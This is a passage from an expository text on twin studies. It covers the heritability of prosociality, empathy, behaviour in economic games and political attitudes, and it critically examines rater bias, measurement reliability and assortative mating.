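Parents' ratings can draw on years of experience with their children and are easy to collect for very large samples. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, analysed 9,424 pairs from the Twins Early Development Study, a long-running British project. Parents rated the twins' prosocial behaviour at ages 2, 3, 4 and 7, and teachers rated it at 7. In the parents' ratings, C fell from an average of 0.47 at age 2 to 0.03 at age 7, while A rose from 0.32 to 0.61. That leaves an E of 0.21 at age 2 and 0.36 at age 7.

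Given these shares, the twin formulas imply correlations of about 0.79 for identical twins and 0.63 for fraternal twins at age 2, and about 0.64 and 0.34 at age 7. Both types of twins became less alike with age, but fraternal twins much more so. The Colorado observers also saw the fraternal correlation fall, but they found far less similarity overall, with correlations of about 0.3 at 14 and 20 months. This suggests that much of the similarity in parents' ratings of two-year-olds comes from how the parents rate them.

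A real change in the children could explain why heritability rises. Older children spend more time outside the family, and their own temperaments influence which friends they make and how adults respond to them. *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006) looked for such a process in 9,319 twin pairs at ages 3, 4 and 7. Parents described their feelings and discipline towards each twin separately. Children whose parents reported more negative feelings and harsher punishment were less prosocial, and this link was largely genetic, plausibly because inconsiderate children provoke harsher treatment. The link between warm parenting and prosocial behaviour was mainly due to the shared environment.

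But for most of these comparisons, the parents supplied both sets of answers. A mother who is exasperated with one twin may describe him as unhelpful and also report being strict with him. A cheerful mother may describe both her twins as kind and herself as affectionate, and the effect of her mood on her answers would then look like an effect of a warm home on the twins. The teachers' ratings at age 7 partly guard against this, because a teacher's opinion of a child does not depend on the mother's mood.

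### How the rater changes the estimate

The work on toddlers' temperament showed that parents who exaggerate the differences between their twins lower the fraternal correlation and so inflate A. Parents can also let their impression of one twin influence their rating of the other, perhaps because they think of "the twins" as a unit. This is called assimilation. It raises both the identical and fraternal correlations, but raises the fraternal one more, so it looks like shared environment.

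This could have produced the British age trend without any change in the children. Suppose that the true correlations at every age are those found at age 7, 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, and that parents of two-year-olds add a fifth of each twin's score to the other twin's rating. The ratings would then correlate at about 0.82 for identical twins and 0.64 for fraternal twins, and the formulas would give an A of about 0.37 and a C of about 0.45, close to Knafo and Plomin's estimates of 0.32 and 0.47 for age 2. Parents of two-year-olds have had little time to learn how their twins differ in character, so they might well blur them to this degree.

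Researchers can look for assimilation in the variance of the ratings. In this example, it makes the ratings of identical twins vary about 10% more than those of fraternal twins, whereas exaggerated differences make them vary less. The Colorado results are also evidence against assimilation as the whole explanation, because C still fell with age even though each twin had a separate observer, who had no impression of the other twin to carry over. The timing differs between the two studies, with C nearly gone by age 3 in Colorado, but C fell with age in both. Unrelated mistakes by observers and parents would be unlikely to produce the same trend.

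Heritability estimates from one informant are harder to defend when no observer has checked them. In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked Israeli mothers to rate their seven-year-old twins on 21 statements, such as "Often volunteers to help others". The answers formed five groups, with a single factor underlying all five. An estimated 69% of the variance in this factor was due to genes, and the rest to the non-shared environment and error. Knafo-Noam and colleagues used only mothers so that differences between raters would not blur the relations between the five groups. This is a good way to test whether sharing and helping belong together, but the way mothers habitually compare their twins could bias the heritability estimate.

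The twin correlations suggest that this matters. They come from 57 identical and 108 same-sex fraternal pairs:

| Facet | rMZ | rDZ | A by the formulas | C by the formulas | A in the published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1.06 | −0.34 | 0.67 |
| Social concern | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.92 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| Kindness | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Helping | 0.54 | 0.01 | 1.06 | −0.52 | 0.44 |
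| Empathic concern | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.16 | −0.38 | 0.76 |

For four of the five facets, the formulas give an impossible negative value for C, as they did for the London questionnaires. The negative values here are roughly one and a half to two and a half standard errors below zero. The published model sets C to zero and treats all genetic effects as additive, but additive effects cannot make fraternal twins as unlike as these mothers reported. With so few pairs, chance could explain part of the discrepancy. Effects that depend on combinations of genes could explain more of it, and so could mothers thinking of one twin as the helpful one. The figure of 69% is therefore best read as a description of how these mothers saw their children.

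A Dutch study averaged both parents' answers to rely less on one informant. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, van der Meulen, Wierenga and colleagues (2020) studied 243 pairs aged 7 to 9 and estimated a heritability of 45% for prosocial behaviour and 59% for empathy. In about a fifth of the families, only one parent answered. Where both did, they agreed only moderately about the same child, at around 0.5 for prosocial behaviour and 0.4 for empathy.

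That modest agreement makes the estimate for empathy surprisingly high. When two ratings correlate at 0.4, what they share makes up 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of the variance in their average. A heritability of 59% would mean that genes account for everything the parents agree on and a little more. Each parent may see a real side of the child that the other misses, and that side may be heritable too. Or some of A may come from how parents think about identical and fraternal twins, a bias that averaging their ratings would not remove if both parents share it.

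Van der Meulen and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment in which children of this age could compensate another person. It found no significant effect of genes or shared environment. They suggest that parents report what a child does across many situations, while the task measures behaviour in just one. If the behaviour varies a good deal from one occasion to the next, a null result on a single task is to be expected and does not refute the parents' reports.

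### Sharing feelings and recognising them

Some abilities involved in empathy can be measured by tests with right and wrong answers, so no one has to rate the child. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested the Israeli twins at the age at which their mothers had described them. The children looked at 24 photographs of children's faces and decided whether each was angry, happy, fearful or sad. They then did the same for 24 recordings of one neutral sentence spoken in different tones. The twins worked in separate rooms with separate experimenters, so they could not copy each other.

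On the test of reading emotions, identical twins' total scores correlated at 0.35 and fraternal twins' at 0.49. Since fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins, the model estimated heritability at zero and attributed 44% of the variance to the shared environment. Controlling for age, sex, family income and the number of other siblings did not reveal any genetic effect. By contrast, mothers' ratings of prosociality in the same group of twins suggested strong genetic influence and no effect of the shared environment.

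Schapira and colleagues had only 59 identical pairs, however, and the 95% interval for heritability extends to 24%. Two earlier studies of older children had instead found substantial genetic influence. In one, with 250 pairs aged 10, genes accounted for 75% of the variance in a general factor of emotion recognition. In the other, with 957 twins aged 9 to 17, genes accounted for 34% to 57% of the variance in recognizing six basic emotions, and shared environment for at most 12%. Age could explain the difference, since heritability often rises during childhood, but nobody has followed the same children through both ages with the same test. Until then, the Israeli result is stronger evidence that families influence emotion recognition at age seven than that genes have no influence.

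*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), a meta-analysis of twin studies, provides context for these conflicting results. It pooled 13 estimates for emotional empathy and 15 for cognitive empathy, the understanding of what another person feels. Emotional empathy was 48.3% heritable (95% interval 41.3% to 50.6%), and cognitive empathy was 26.9% heritable (18.1% to 35.8%). The intervals do not overlap, which supports the contrast much more firmly than the adjective checklists from which Davis and colleagues suggested it in 1994. In performance tests of cognitive empathy, the shared environment accounted for another 11.9% of the variance (2.6% to 21.0%).

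Part of the gap in heritability may come from measurement error. The Israeli emotion test had an internal reliability of 0.70. If other measures of cognitive empathy were no more reliable, a true heritability of 38% would shrink to about 27%. Measures of emotional empathy contain error too, so correcting both would leave a gap of uncertain size. The shared-environment effect is harder to explain by random error, which lowers C as well as A. Families that talk about feelings, or show them openly, may give all their children practice in recognising them.

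The Colorado study fits this idea only loosely. By 36 months, shared environment still influenced only one score, the cognitive measure of hypothesis testing when the examiner was the victim, where it explained 38% of the variance. But at 24 months the same score had shown a genetic effect of similar size, beyond the common factor, and no separate effect of shared environment. Such a reversal within a year looks more like sampling error than development.

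### Games with real money

For adults, economists had already designed games in which being kind means giving up money. Two or more strangers divide real money under fixed rules, usually without learning who the others are. The anonymity removes much of the reward for appearing generous, and the fixed rules give every twin the same choice.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so people who reject small offers give up money to punish what they see as unfairness. Björn Wallace, David Cesarini and colleagues published the first twin study of this game in 2007, using Swedish twins. According to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*, 329 pairs took part, and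 each person played once in each role. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports that the average responder demanded at least about five dollars, a third of the pot.

Wallace and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation in responders' decisions to genes and the rest to the non-shared environment. Cesarini told Scientific American that a fraternal twin's behaviour did not predict the other twin's at all. If heritability were 42%, genetic effects were purely additive and the shared environment had no effect, the correlation between fraternal twins would be about 0.21. Parents did not rate these twins, so parental contrast cannot explain the shortfall. The remaining explanations are chance, combinations of genes, or some influence that makes identical twins behave especially alike.

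Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013) point out in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* that the study detected no genetic influence on proposers' offers. These offers are hard to interpret in any case, because a generous person and a selfish person who fears rejection may both offer half.

The dictator game removes that ambiguity, because the other player has to accept whatever the "dictator" gives. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, used a version of it to measure twins' giving, and other choices to measure their attitude to risk. They concluded that genes explain about 20% of the variation in these preferences. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, quote a higher figure from the same work for giving alone, with 31% of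 the variation due to genes and 69% to the non-shared environment, which covers influences other than genes and a shared home.

In the trust game an investor sends some of her money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. Cesarini and colleagues ran this game with twins in Sweden and the United States in 2008. The table gives the genetic and non-shared shares that Hiraishi and colleagues report, and the C that remains when both are subtracted from 1:

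| Measure | Country | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | United States | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Trust | Sweden | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Trustworthiness | United States | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Trustworthiness | Sweden | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Trustworthiness had a higher heritability than trust in both countries. It is also closer to what most people mean by prosocial behaviour, since the trustee gives up money with no prospect of return, while the investor may only be making a bet.

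Questionnaires about trust can give very different heritability estimates from games. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) estimated a broad heritability of 57% for general trust in other people and 51% for trust in friends, among more than 7,000 twins from the British project. These figures are not strictly comparable with the game results, because they include the effects of combinations of genes as well as additive effects and because the twins were younger, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

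Small changes to a game can also change the heritability estimate. *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* (2017) reports an experiment in which some female twins decided how much of their own money to send to another player, and others decided how much of the other player's money to take. Sending showed some heritability and no effect of shared environment, while taking showed an effect of shared environment and no heritability. Perhaps families teach suspicion more than trust, but taking another player's money may measure greed as well as distrust, and the contrast needs to be replicated.

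### A game for groups

Unlike these two-person games, the public goods game is played in a group. It models situations such as paying taxes or protecting a fishery, where everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains by leaving it to the others. Hiraishi and colleagues ran it with Japanese twins. Each member of a group of four received 20 points, worth about 20 US cents each, and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four.

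Each point in the pot returns 0.4 points to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains overall. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 points. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

The twins decided how much to give without knowing what the others gave. They also stated how much they would give if the others' average contribution were 1 point, 2 points, and so on up to 20, which showed each person's whole strategy instead of a single move. On average, twins gave 2.4 points when the others gave 1 and 9.7 when the others gave 20, but individuals varied widely. In a later online version, about 44% gave more as others gave more, and about 25% gave nothing whatever the others did.

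Hiraishi and colleagues analysed 98 identical and 29 fraternal twin pairs who played in a university hall, seated across the room from their twins. Heritability was 6% for how much people gave without knowing what the others gave. When the decision depended on what the others gave, heritability rose from 8% when the others gave least to 13% when the others gave most. In the online version, which had 64 identical and 22 fraternal pairs and a better rate of return, heritability was 22% for giving without that knowledge, and otherwise rose from 16% to 26% as the others gave more. Hiraishi and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have preserved genetic differences in how people respond to cooperative partners.

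The data are too limited to support that idea. In the university sample, the interval for heritability ran from zero to 22% in the least generous setting and from 1% to 31% in the most generous. The statistical model also required every share of variance to be positive, so its average estimate of heritability could not be zero, even if twins' decisions were uncorrelated. For the blind decision, the correlations were only 0.05 for identical twins and −0.45 for fraternal twins, so an estimate of 6% is hardly evidence of any genetic effect.

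Hiraishi and colleagues then simulated many thousands of random groupings of the online players and calculated what each player would earn. In games of a few rounds, cooperative players earned less than others, but in games of 100 rounds, those who gave generously at the start or in response to generous partners tended to earn more. The heritability of earnings was 30% with two rounds, 15% with 10 or 20, and 19% with 100. The intervals around these estimates are also wide. Still, the simulation illustrates that genes can influence a strategy without influencing its payoff to the same extent, because the payoff also depends on who else is playing.

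### What one decision can measure

Seventy-three twins played both versions of the public goods game, about three years apart, and their two blind decisions correlated at only 0.24. If a person's behaviour barely predicts what she does three years later, her twin's behaviour can hardly predict it better, so low heritability is almost guaranteed.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Treat a score as the sum of a stable tendency and a random error, and let R, the reliability, be the share of the variance that comes from the stable tendency. Test–retest reliability estimates R as the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. As with unreliable questionnaires, random error lowers A and C and raises E, and R sets the amount, provided that the twins' errors are unrelated:

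observed A = R × true A

observed C = R × true C

observed E = 1 − R × (true A + true C)

Suppose the stable tendency to be altruistic has an A of 0.60 and no C. This is close to what Rushton and colleagues estimated for their altruism questionnaire after correcting for unreliable items, and their correction implies an R of about 0.85. If a single game has an R of 0.24, averaging four independent sessions would raise R to 4 × 0.24/(1 + 3 × 0.24), or about 0.56.

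| Measure of the same tendency | R | Observed A | Observed E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Average of four games | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| One game | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

A heritability of 51% in a questionnaire and 14% in a game could thus come from the same genetic influence. The large E in most game studies is weak evidence that private experiences make people generous or mean, because much of it may consist of mood, misunderstanding and passing whims. The same reasoning applies to the toddlers in Colorado, whose concern in one setting poorly predicted their concern in another.

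Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed A by R, but a low R magnifies any uncertainty. For the online game, 0.22/0.24 gives a corrected heritability of 92%, and the original interval of 2% to 44% becomes 8% to 183%, which is too wide to support a useful conclusion. When Hiraishi and colleagues reanalysed the online data using the results of their first experiment as a starting point, the heritability of the blind decision fell to 8%, which corrects to 33%.

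Some evidence also suggests that 0.24 is too low a value for R. When others gave most, the online estimates of A and C add up to 0.41, so identical twins' decisions were more alike than the same person's decisions in the two experiments (0.23). The rules had changed between the experiments, and returning players had some practice. In the online game, 37% of them gave nothing in any conditional decision, against 21% of newcomers. People may also have changed in the three years between the experiments. But nobody supervised the online players, and any twins who discussed the game at home would have pushed the correlations up.

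Larger studies give more reason to trust games as measures. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, which covers more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, concludes that cooperative behaviour is stable across settings and over time. It also notes that games alone cannot show whether the stability comes from genes or environment. If its conclusion is right, the low heritabilities from single games reflect poor measurement of a real disposition. Estimating how heritable that disposition is would require twins to play several games on several days.

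### Twin studies since 2020

Newer experiments partly address this by collecting many decisions from each person. In *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had 93 pairs of young twins in Beijing play the ultimatum game 48 times as responders while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The offers ranged from 4% to 50% of the sum. Half supposedly came from people and half from a computer, but the experimenters had set them all in advance. How often the twins accepted offers from people was 37% heritable, which is close to the 42% Wallace found in a different country with a different version of the game.

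Jin and colleagues also modelled how each player decided. In their model, a player starts with an idea of what share is fair, compares each offer with it, and then shifts the idea towards the offers that people actually make. In twin models that left out shared environment, the starting idea was 41% heritable and the speed of adjustment 36%. With shared environment included, the estimate for the speed of adjustment dropped to 25%, with an interval from zero to 55%. Jin and colleagues estimated heritability only for measures on which identical twins were clearly, or almost clearly, more alike than fraternal twins, which tends to select high values. All the decisions also came from one session, so a twin's mood that day could affect every one of them.

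In the 2024 study *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for*, adolescent twins chose, with no opponent, between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later for themselves, a friend or a stranger. Willingness to wait correlated at 0.31 for identical twins and 0.47 for fraternal twins. Estimated heritability was zero, though the interval reached 50%, and the shared environment accounted for an estimated 37% of the variation. Results were almost the same when twins waited for a friend as when they waited for themselves, so the task may measure attitudes to waiting more than concern for others.

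The Beijing experiment raises a similar doubt about fairness. The twins accepted fewer offers from people than from the computer, so they did care who made the offer. But identical twins were almost as alike in how often they accepted the computer's offers as in how often they accepted people's. Since a computer cannot be greedy and rejecting its offer punishes nobody, some of what twins share in this game may be an attitude to small sums of money or a readiness to say yes, which would make them alike even if their ideas of fairness differed.

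## Political attitudes in twins and their families, 2005 to 2019

Until 2005 political scientists argued about whether childhood or later experience does more to form people's opinions, and few considered that genes might also play a part. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) raised this possibility in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*. They reanalysed a 1980s postal survey of twins recruited through Virginia's birth records and an association of retired people. The twins had answered "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain" to 28 short prompts, such as "school prayer", "property tax" and "the draft". About 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 same-sex fraternal pairs answered a typical item.

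### Opinions and party loyalty

Alford and colleagues also added the answers up into an index of conservatism, with one point for each conservative answer, minus one for each liberal answer and zero for "uncertain". The published shares sometimes differ from the twin formulas by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding:

| Measure | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
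| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Number of items with a definite opinion | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Feelings about the two main parties | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on every item. Heritability ranged from 0.18 for "liberals" to 0.41 for "school prayer" and "property tax". The index of all 28 items has a smaller E than the average item because the effects of passing whims and misread questions tend to cancel out across answers, as they do across repeated games.

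Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, point out that an undecided answer on the index may come from someone who doesn't care, or who doesn't know what "busing" means, rather than someone halfway between the two sides. Frequent "uncertain" answers also pull a person's score towards zero, so the index partly measures readiness to take sides, which was 36% heritable.

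Heritability estimates for single items vary more between countries than the averages do. On 12 similar items, the average heritability was 0.32 in Virginia and 0.31 in Australia. But the estimate for "socialism" was 0.35 in Virginia and 0.14 in Australia, and the estimate for immigration was 0.32 in Virginia and 0.07 in Australia. The Australian prompt for immigration was "nonwhite immigration", so the two surveys may have measured different attitudes.

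Party affiliation showed the reverse of the usual pattern, with a C about three times as large as A. Alford and colleagues had expected this by analogy with religion, where upbringing largely decides which church people belong to. The exception applied only to belonging to a party, since feelings about the parties gave much the same shares as other attitudes. Alford and colleagues also used the contrast to defend their method, arguing that a flaw that inflated heritability in twin studies should have inflated the figure for party affiliation too. This is a good argument against a bias that affects all traits equally, but a weaker one against the possibility that identical twins discuss issues with each other more than fraternal twins do, while twins of both types simply take on the family's party.

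Older research on parents and children offers some independent support. Alford and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which children's opinions matched their parents' about equally well whether the family was close or distant, strict or permissive, and however often it discussed politics. If parents passed on their opinions mainly by teaching them, close and talkative families should have shown more resemblance. Party loyalty depended more on how the family lived, as one would expect from the twin results.

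### The dispute over equal environments

Critics replied that identical twins share more friends, see more of each other as adults and receive more similar treatment than fraternal twins, and that any of these could make their politics more alike. One critic, Evan Charney, wrote that the genetic claim, if true, would require "nothing less than a revision of our understanding of all of human history". Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues quote this remark in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010) and grant that identical twins more often share a bedroom and friends. The equal environments assumption fails only if such sharing affects political attitudes. The sharing would have to raise the identical twins' correlation by 0.22 to account for the whole genetic estimate for the conservatism index.

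One test uses twins whose parents are wrong about whether they are identical or fraternal, which is a common mistake. Fraternal twins whose parents thought them identical were not as alike as real identical twins. This rules out the parents' belief as the main reason identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. It provides little evidence about the effect of strangers' reactions to how alike two people look, or of the closeness that identical twins create between themselves. The studies that Hatemi and colleagues cite for this test date from the 1970s, long before the dispute about politics.

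In the 1986 attitude study, how often twins saw each other had a slight negative correlation with how alike they were in conservatism, so frequent contact in adulthood can't explain much of identical twins' similarity. But a measure of present contact may not reflect contact in the teenage years, and close twins who try to be different from each other could hide a real effect of contact in other pairs. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used new data to test purely environmental explanations of twins' ideological similarity and found little support for them.

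When twins grow up in different homes, their similarity can't come from being raised by the same parents. Schwabe and colleagues report a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism from the Minnesota study of such twins. Similar adoptive homes could still inflate this figure. Alford and colleagues reply that adoption agencies seldom knew which twins were identical, so they can't have placed identical twins in more similar homes than fraternal twins. This addresses the problem for comparisons between the two types of twins, but not for estimates based on identical twins alone, because any similarity between their homes adds directly to the correlation.

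Hatemi and colleagues used ordinary brothers and sisters for a further test. Fraternal twins and ordinary siblings are equally related, so if being a twin makes people politically alike, fraternal twins should be more alike than siblings. The table averages the correlations that Hatemi and colleagues give for the 28 items:

| Pairs of the same sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.46 | 0.47 |
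| Fraternal twins | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary siblings | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Parent and child | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The correlation between fraternal twins was higher than that between non-twin siblings by 0.04 in men and 0.06 in women, possibly because twins are the same age and in the same class at school. If this raises the correlations for identical and fraternal twins equally, it doesn't affect the heritability estimate (A), which is twice the difference between them. If it raised the correlation for identical twins by a further 0.05, A would be too high by 0.10, and correcting for this would lower the average heritability of an item from 0.32 to 0.22.

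In the formal version of this test, the twin-specific environment was statistically significant in six of 56 tests, where chance alone would produce about three. Hatemi and colleagues concluded that unequal environments cannot be responsible for most of the genetic estimates. The test is less decisive than that, because several estimates of around 0.10 were not significant but would matter if they were real. It also detects only environmental effects common to both types of twins. An effect confined to identical twins requires only that fraternal twins have no more in common than ordinary siblings do, not that they have no environment in common, as Hatemi and colleagues argue. For instance, if people constantly mistake identical twins for each other and this makes the twins think alike, the comparison with siblings would not reveal it.

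### What the rest of the family adds

The survey behind both studies eventually covered about 30,000 people, including nearly 15,000 twins, 4,400 of their spouses, 2,400 parents and 3,200 siblings. Data from each kind of relative help separate influences that can't be told apart using twins alone. Comparing spouses shows how far people choose partners who think like them. If children resemble their parents more than shared genes predict, that would suggest that parents pass on opinions by teaching or example. Nearly 4,000 twins aged 50 or over answered the same items again about two years later, so Hatemi and colleagues could estimate how much of E came from unstable answers.

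With all of this in one model, the heritability of most attitudes was between 0.3 and 0.7. The direct influence of parents' opinions never exceeded 0.11 and was usually below 0.05. For party affiliation, heritability was only 0.13 in men and 0.10 in women, while the parents' influence reached 0.16 and 0.22. A related study found that the strength of people's attachment to a party, whichever party it was, is strongly heritable. Genes may thus influence how loyal people are to a party more than which party they choose. The small role for parents needs to be checked in families where parents and children share no genes. An abstract on adoptive and biological families, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021), reports nongenetic transmission from both parents for most of the attitudes studied.

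The highest heritabilities in this model should be read with caution. For "living together", heritability (A) was 0.84 in women and 0.40 in men, a difference that is hard to believe. The model also included the covariance between genes and environment, which was −0.23 for women on this item and offsets part of A, leaving a total of 0.61. The covariance was negative for most items, which Hatemi and colleagues took to mean that social forces often work against people's genetic leanings.

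The low correlations between parents and children may have a simpler explanation than a negative covariance. Suppose additive genetics (A) accounts for 0.47 of the variance in an average item and shared environment (C) for none. Suppose also that people choose spouses by the attitude itself, and that spouses correlate at 0.41, the average that Alford and colleagues found. Additive genetics then predicts correlations of 0.28 for siblings and 0.33 for parent and child. Siblings in the survey came close to this, but parents and children correlated at only 0.20 to 0.26. A negative covariance can account for that gap in the model, but the gap could also arise if genes affect attitudes differently at 25 and at 55, or if the prompts mean different things to the two generations. Hatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they left effects of age out of the model.

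The correction for unstable answers raises a similar doubt. It attributed 38% of the variance in men's overall conservatism and 34% in women's to measurement error, which left only about 1% for lasting effects of experiences that twins do not share. Identical twins' answers would then match each other about as closely as one person's answers given two years apart. Personal experience may have that little lasting effect on ideology, or the error estimate may be too high. *The Genetic and Environmental Foundations of Political, Psychological, Social, and Economic Behaviors* (Hatemi, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reported a correlation of 0.75 between young Australians' ideology scores two years apart, which puts instability at about 25%.

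### How couples make fraternal twins more alike

Spouses' scores on the conservatism index correlated at 0.65 in the Virginia survey, compared with 0.23 for height. In *A political animal in the genes*, Khan quotes a review that gives a range of 0.65 to 0.71 for long-term couples, higher than for almost any other psychological trait. When both parents carry genes that incline them toward similar political views, each child is likely to inherit such genes from both, so siblings differ less.

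The size of the effect follows from the rule already applied to the Australian twins, that fraternal twins have (1 + Aμ)/2 of the genetic effects in common, where μ is the correlation between spouses. When the home has no influence at all, so that rMZ = A, the usual formula for C then gives

apparent C = 2rDZ − rMZ = A(1 + Aμ) − A = A²μ

and the same amount disappears from the estimate of A. The table applies this to a trait with an A of 0.65 and a true C of zero, which matches the identical twins' correlation on the Virginia index:

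| Spouses' correlation | Genetic effects in common, fraternal twins | rDZ | A by the formulas | C by the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 63% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 | 71% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 73% | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The Virginia twins' actual figures were an rDZ of 0.43, an A of 0.43 and a C of 0.22. Mating this selective could therefore account for all the apparent influence of the home on overall conservatism, and the true heritability could be well above 0.43. Alford and colleagues tried to correct for selective mating by controlling for how closely the twins' parents agreed, which raised A to 0.53 and lowered C to 0.11. Only 304 pairs had the necessary data, and the standard error of the corrected A is about 0.18, so the rise from 0.43 is only weak evidence that selective mating had lowered the original estimate.

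The same arithmetic shows that the home does matter for party affiliation and attitudes to abortion. Identical twins' party affiliations correlated at 0.55, so even perfect matching between spouses could produce an apparent C of only 0.55², or 0.30, but the observed C was 0.41. On abortion, identical twins correlated at 0.64, fraternal twins at 0.52 and spouses at 0.63, and an A of 0.30 with a C of 0.35 reproduces all three figures. Allowing for the choice of partner raises heritability only from 0.25 to 0.30. The full family model gave a higher A, of about 0.4, and put the combined influence of home, parents and twinship at 0.13 to 0.16, mainly because ordinary siblings agreed about abortion less than twins did.

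All of this assumes that people choose partners for their attitudes or for something closely tied to them. If they match on background instead, as in the rival model for the Australian data, the shared-environment effect (C) may be real. Hatemi and colleagues found that the correlations between spouses persisted among people with the same denomination, church attendance, income and education. This counts against matching on these kinds of background, but not against matching on subtler ones, such as the politics of a couple's friends.

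Similarity between spouses could also explain the shared-environment estimate in the largest collection of twin data on ideology. In 2014 Hatemi and other researchers pooled more than 12,000 pairs from nine studies in Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, according to ScienceNordic. Schwabe and colleagues give the average shares as 0.40 for genes, 0.18 for the shared environment (C) and 0.42 for the non-shared environment, which imply a correlation of 0.58 between identical twins. If that correlation were entirely genetic and spouses also correlated at 0.58, the average in a recent meta-analysis of political values, the twin formulas would still give a C of 0.20. The pooled C of 0.18 is therefore weak evidence that families shape ideology, despite the large sample.

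The 2015 study's results for young Australians do not fit an additive genetic model as well. Ideology scores correlated at 0.67 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, whereas additive genes and a spouse correlation of 0.65 predict about 0.48 for fraternal twins. There were only about 150 fraternal pairs, and they included brother-sister pairs, who may differ for reasons that don't apply to same-sex pairs. Still, the shortfall is more than two standard errors. Effects that depend on combinations of genes, or something that makes only identical twins alike, could explain it.

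### Authoritarianism and dominance in German families

German researchers have studied two attitudes that underlie many political opinions. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for security, convention and obedience over social change, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. In one study, twins described themselves and acquaintances also described them, and the researchers analysed only what the descriptions had in common. This removes random error and each rater's habits of judgement, including the flattering answers that also distort questionnaires on altruism. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) summarises the study's results.

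For authoritarianism, the corrected correlations were 0.88 for identical and 0.60 for fraternal twins, which gives an A of 0.56 and a C of 0.32. The twins' parents correlated at 0.45. If A were really 0.88, this would produce an apparent C of 0.35, so again the home need not have had any influence. For dominance, the twin correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives an A of 0.08 and a C of 0.58. The parents correlated at 0.42, which can explain a C of at most 0.18. When the researchers included the parents in the model, the shared influences on both attitudes shrank, and what remained was mostly common to the twins' own generation rather than passed down from parents. Shared friends are a plausible source. The result for dominance may be peculiar to this sample, though, because other studies have found a genetic share of about 30% and a shared environmental share of about 10%.

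Kandler and colleagues then studied 1,440 twin families, including 435 other siblings and about 2,000 parents. They drew the families at random from German population registers, a clear improvement on using volunteers. After correction for measurement error, experiences specific to one person accounted for 14% of the variance in authoritarianism and 37% in dominance. Parents' nongenetic influence on their children's authoritarianism was statistically significant, and so was passive gene–environment correlation, which arises when parents who pass on certain genes also provide a home that reinforces the genes' effects. Neither was significant for dominance. Environments shared only by twins contributed to both attitudes.

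These results weaken two conclusions from Virginia, that parents hardly pass on their views and that twinship hardly matters. The results may differ because of the attitudes measured, the country or the decade. The German survey also measured each attitude with only four statements, such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue". Internal reliability was 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for dominance, so the shares corrected for unreliability depend heavily on that correction.

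### After leaving home

Adult identical twins are clearly more alike in their politics than adult fraternal twins, but this does not seem to be true of children and teenagers. Hatemi and others asked American twins about their political attitudes every two years between the ages of 8 and 18, and found no difference in how alike the two types of twins were. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) reports that a sizeable genetic influence appears in the early twenties, among those who have left their parents' home, and then remains stable through adult life. Schwabe and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of conservatism from childhood to age 75, which also found that the change came at about age 20.

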